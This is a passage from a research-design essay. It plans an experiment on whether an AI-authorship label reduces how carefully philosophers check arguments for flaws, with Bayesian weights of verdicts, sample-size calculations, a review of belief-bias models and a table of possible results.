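| Case | Weight of an approval | Chance it is sound after an approval | Weight of a rejection | Chance it is flawed after a rejection |
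|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human label** | 1.72 | 63% | 3.6 | 78% |
| **AI label halves checking** | 1.28 | 56% | 2.1 | 67% |
| **AI label makes non-checkers more lenient** | 1.64 | 62% | 5.5 | 85% |
| **Everyone checks** | 3.0 | 75% | 7.0 | 88% |

Even when 60% of readers check, an approval raises the probability that an argument is sound only from 50% to 63%, because it might have come from someone who would have approved anything. Non-checkers give 64% of the approvals that flawed arguments receive in the first case and 86% in the second. Knowing which philosophers had checked would make the approvals much more informative, since a checker's approval triples the odds that an argument is sound and a non-checker's leaves them unchanged.

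Rejections are more informative than approvals in all four cases, because few readers reject a sound argument. When the AI label makes non-checkers more lenient, rejections become even more informative, because most of the remaining ones come from people who found the flaw. Approvals would be more informative in a group whose non-checkers rejected nearly everything.

Real decisions can yield weights as low as these. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When people disagreed with an AI system, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Their change of mind therefore had a weight of 1.7 (34/20).

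People in these studies were reluctant to follow AI advice, but this did not make them good at telling when it was wrong. The AI system disagreed with the person and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in about 13. Combined with the adoption rates, these figures imply that the system was right in about 57% of the cases where people overruled it. A philosopher who is proud of being hard to persuade might similarly reject many AI-written arguments without being good at identifying the flawed ones. However, Berger and colleagues' participants were choosing between two answers, not assessing a chain of reasoning.

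A second approval adds evidence if the philosophers judge independently. Two approvals with a weight of 1.72 each then have a combined weight of 2.96, which raises a 50% probability to 75%. But philosophers will tend to miss the same flaws, because some are harder to find. If checkers catch half of the flaws every time and the other half only 40% of the time, they still catch 70% on average, but the combined weight of two approvals falls to 2.6.

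The right weight also depends on how one models an unreliable judge. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares several Bayesian models of how far to trust a source and finds that subtle differences in their assumptions change their behavior. The checking model assumes that reviewers who don't check approve sound and flawed arguments equally often. This would be wrong if, for instance, flawed arguments also tended to be less pleasant to read. Sound twins make that unlikely in the experiment, but it could easily be true of ordinary philosophy papers.

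A philosopher's six verdicts may not show whether she checks the arguments. Suppose that each philosopher checks either everything or nothing, and that 60% are checkers. Someone who approves all six arguments, three sound and three flawed, has about a 10% chance of being a checker. Someone who judges all six correctly has about a 99% chance. But if she approves the sound arguments and rejects just one of the flawed ones, the chance is about 51%, close to the initial 60%. Her explanation of that one rejection would be better evidence of whether she checked than the other five verdicts.

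### How many judgments the experiment needs

To find out whether an AI label reduces checking, experimenters have to compare two gaps, each of which is the difference between two approval rates. This takes four cells: sound and flawed arguments under each label. If the true gap falls from 0.36 to 0.18, the number of judgments needed in each cell for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level is:

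n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.120 + 0.250 + 0.141 + 0.228) ÷ 0.18² ≈ 179

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket contains p(1 − p) for each of the four approval rates, which measures how much that rate varies by chance.

Four cells of 179 judgments each require 716 judgments, or about 120 philosophers reading six arguments each. This treats every judgment as independent, but one person's judgments usually resemble each other. If each philosopher checks either all six arguments or none, the experiment needs about 180 philosophers. These totals don't include the instructed groups.

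It is much easier to detect a gap in approval between sound and flawed arguments than to detect a change in that gap. About 23 judgments in each of two cells would be enough to show that philosophers approve sound arguments more often than flawed ones. Showing that a label halves this gap takes eight times as many judgments per cell, and four cells instead of two. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that even when a second factor eliminates an effect, detecting that change takes twice as many people per cell as detecting the original effect. The number rises quickly if the factor only weakens the effect.

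Many psychology studies are too small to test interactions. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from recent articles in influential psychology journals and found that their median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%. It also reports that a mixed design, in which each person experiences some of the conditions being compared, increases that chance considerably. A study in which each philosopher judges both sound and flawed arguments has such a design. If a philosopher is generous to every argument, she approves more of both kinds, and the gap between her two approval rates stays about the same.

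If the label reduced checking by a quarter instead of a half, the experiment would need about 720 judgments per cell, or at least 480 philosophers. It would need about as many to show that an AI label halves checking of AI-written arguments but has no effect on human-written ones, since this comparison has eight cells. So experimenters should choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

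Counting correct explanations requires fewer judgments. If checking halves, the share of readers who reject a flawed argument and identify the flaw falls from 42% to 21%. Detecting this drop takes about 73 judgments of flawed arguments under each label, or 146 in total instead of 716. Experimenters still need the sound versions of the arguments to measure false alarms, but they could make correct explanations their main measure and the gap a secondary one.

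Adding philosophers doesn't make up for having too few arguments, because some flaws may be easy to miss under an AI label while others are obvious under any label. Suppose the label reduces the gap by 0.18 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across topics. However many philosophers took part, the chance of detecting an effect that generalises to other arguments would be at most about 70% with 12 topics and about 94% with 24.

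### Belief bias and the choice of model

Psychologists who study belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, have argued for years over whether results like these reflect poorer reasoning or greater leniency. For example, belief bias leads many people to accept this invalid argument: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers.

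Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the results of a classic 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard:

| | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Believable conclusion** | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| **Unbelievable conclusion** | 46% | 8% | 38 points |

When conclusions were believable, people accepted valid and invalid arguments at similar rates, which psychologists long took as a sign that people reason less well about believable conclusions. The acceptance rates in this experiment are so extreme that an analysis using signal detection theory leads to the same interpretation. With less extreme rates, the interpretation can depend on the model used.

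*On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Klauer, Musch and Naumer, 2000) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that the data were too sparse to decide between theories. *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets* (Winiger, Singmann and Kellen, 2018) explains why. Verdicts of "yes" or "no" on valid and invalid arguments give two independent numbers, but a full model has at least three unknowns. The checking model has four unknowns, so it has the same problem.

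Klauer and colleagues' model closely resembles the checking model. In it, a person either works out whether an argument is valid and answers correctly, or guesses. To get more data, Klauer and colleagues told three groups that one sixth, half or five sixths of the arguments were valid. They assumed that this would change how people guessed but not how well they reasoned. Their analysis suggested that a believable conclusion affects both guessing and reasoning.

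Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) reached a different conclusion using signal detection theory. They had people rate their confidence in each verdict and used the ratings to estimate how acceptance of valid and invalid arguments changes as people become more lenient. In their analysis, a believable conclusion made people more willing to accept both kinds of argument but no worse at telling them apart.

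In the checking model, if non-checkers become more lenient, both approval rates rise by the same amount and the gap stays the same. In signal detection theory, a more lenient criterion usually changes the gap. Suppose philosophers approve 86% of sound arguments and 50% of flawed ones, then lower their standards without becoming worse at telling the two apart. If they now approve 65% of flawed arguments, signal detection theory predicts that they approve about 93% of sound ones. The gap has shrunk from 36 to 28 percentage points, which an experimenter using the checking model would interpret as a fall in checking from 60% to 46%.

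The opposite mistake is also possible. If the AI label only makes non-checkers more lenient, the approval rates rise from 0.86 to 0.92 and from 0.50 to 0.56. In a signal detection analysis, d′ would then rise from 1.08 to 1.25, as if the label had made philosophers better at recognising flaws.

The dispute continued after 2010. As Trippas and colleagues recount in their paper on fonts, Klauer and Kellen replied with a revised model that fitted the data better and again implied that belief affects reasoning. Dube and colleagues answered that the revised model fitted better only because it was more flexible.

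Later evidence mostly favours leniency. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found no overall effect of belief on how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. They used only signal detection models, so they did not test Klauer and colleagues' approach directly. Winiger and colleagues used a model like Klauer's and added "I don't know" as a possible answer. When their 354 participants had to guess, they accepted about 70% of believable conclusions and about 40% of unbelievable ones. The evidence on whether belief also affected reasoning was inconclusive. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) sided with leniency in *Belief bias is response bias*.

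But Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that belief affected accuracy for complex arguments, though not for simple ones. Averages can also hide differences between people. In one study that Trippas, Kellen and colleagues reanalysed, participants who had solved at least one of three trick questions were better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions (d′ = 1.38) than arguments with believable ones (0.91). Those who had solved none did slightly worse with unbelievable conclusions (0.49 compared with 0.55). Philosophers probably resemble the first group, and their arguments are more complex than any syllogism, so agreeing with a conclusion may well make a philosopher worse at checking the argument for it.

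Philosophers' confidence ratings would help show which model fits their verdicts better, but six ratings per person may not be enough to decide. Experimenters can instead analyse the results both ways and rely on conclusions that hold under both. If philosophers checked half as often, for example, both measures would show it, because the gap would fall from 0.36 to 0.18 and d′ from 1.08 to 0.57. If the gap changed little while both approval rates rose sharply, the two analyses would not support the same conclusion.

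A different task could avoid much of the problem. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley showed people two arguments at once and asked which was valid. People had to choose exactly one, so being lenient could not help or hurt them. Philosophers could be asked to choose between a flawed argument and a sound one on a different topic, because seeing a flawed argument beside the sound version of the same argument would reveal the altered step. But this task does not measure how often they would approve each argument on its own, so it can't show how strongly an endorsement indicates that an argument is sound.

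### Possible results

Even with 179 judgments per cell, if experimenters find no difference between the gaps under two labels, the true difference could still be as large as about 0.13. In the model, a fall in checking from 60% to 39% would produce a difference that large. "Similar" in the table below should therefore mean that the results rule out any difference large enough to matter, and experimenters should decide in advance how large that is.

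| Result | What it would support | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar small gaps for AI-written arguments and human-authored controls** | Philosophers have a general weakness in catching these flaws, whoever wrote the text | The flaws are too hard, which would also leave instructed readers with a small gap |
| **Smaller gap for AI-written arguments than for human-authored controls, under the same label** | Something about AI-written text discourages checking or hides flaws | The texts are badly matched |
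| **Smaller gap under an AI label for the same texts, with similar gaps in the instructed groups** | Philosophers check less when they think an AI system is the author, as deference would predict | A change in leniency, if signal detection theory is the better model |
| **Similar gaps, but higher approval of both sound and flawed arguments under an AI label** | The label makes philosophers more lenient without reducing checking | Less checking offset by better checking |
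| **Similar gaps, but lower approval of both under an AI label** | Philosophers distrust AI-written work but check it about as often | Participants guessed the purpose and tried to look strict |
| **Smaller gap for polished prose than for plain prose** | Fluency discourages checking or makes flaws harder to see | The editor accidentally repaired or added a flaw |
| **Small gap among readers told to check every step** | Philosophers lack the skill to find these flaws, or the items are poor | Participants ignored the instruction |
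| **Large gaps for every kind of text and label** | Most philosophers checked, and did it well | The flaws were too easy, or the warning about mistakes made readers unusually careful |
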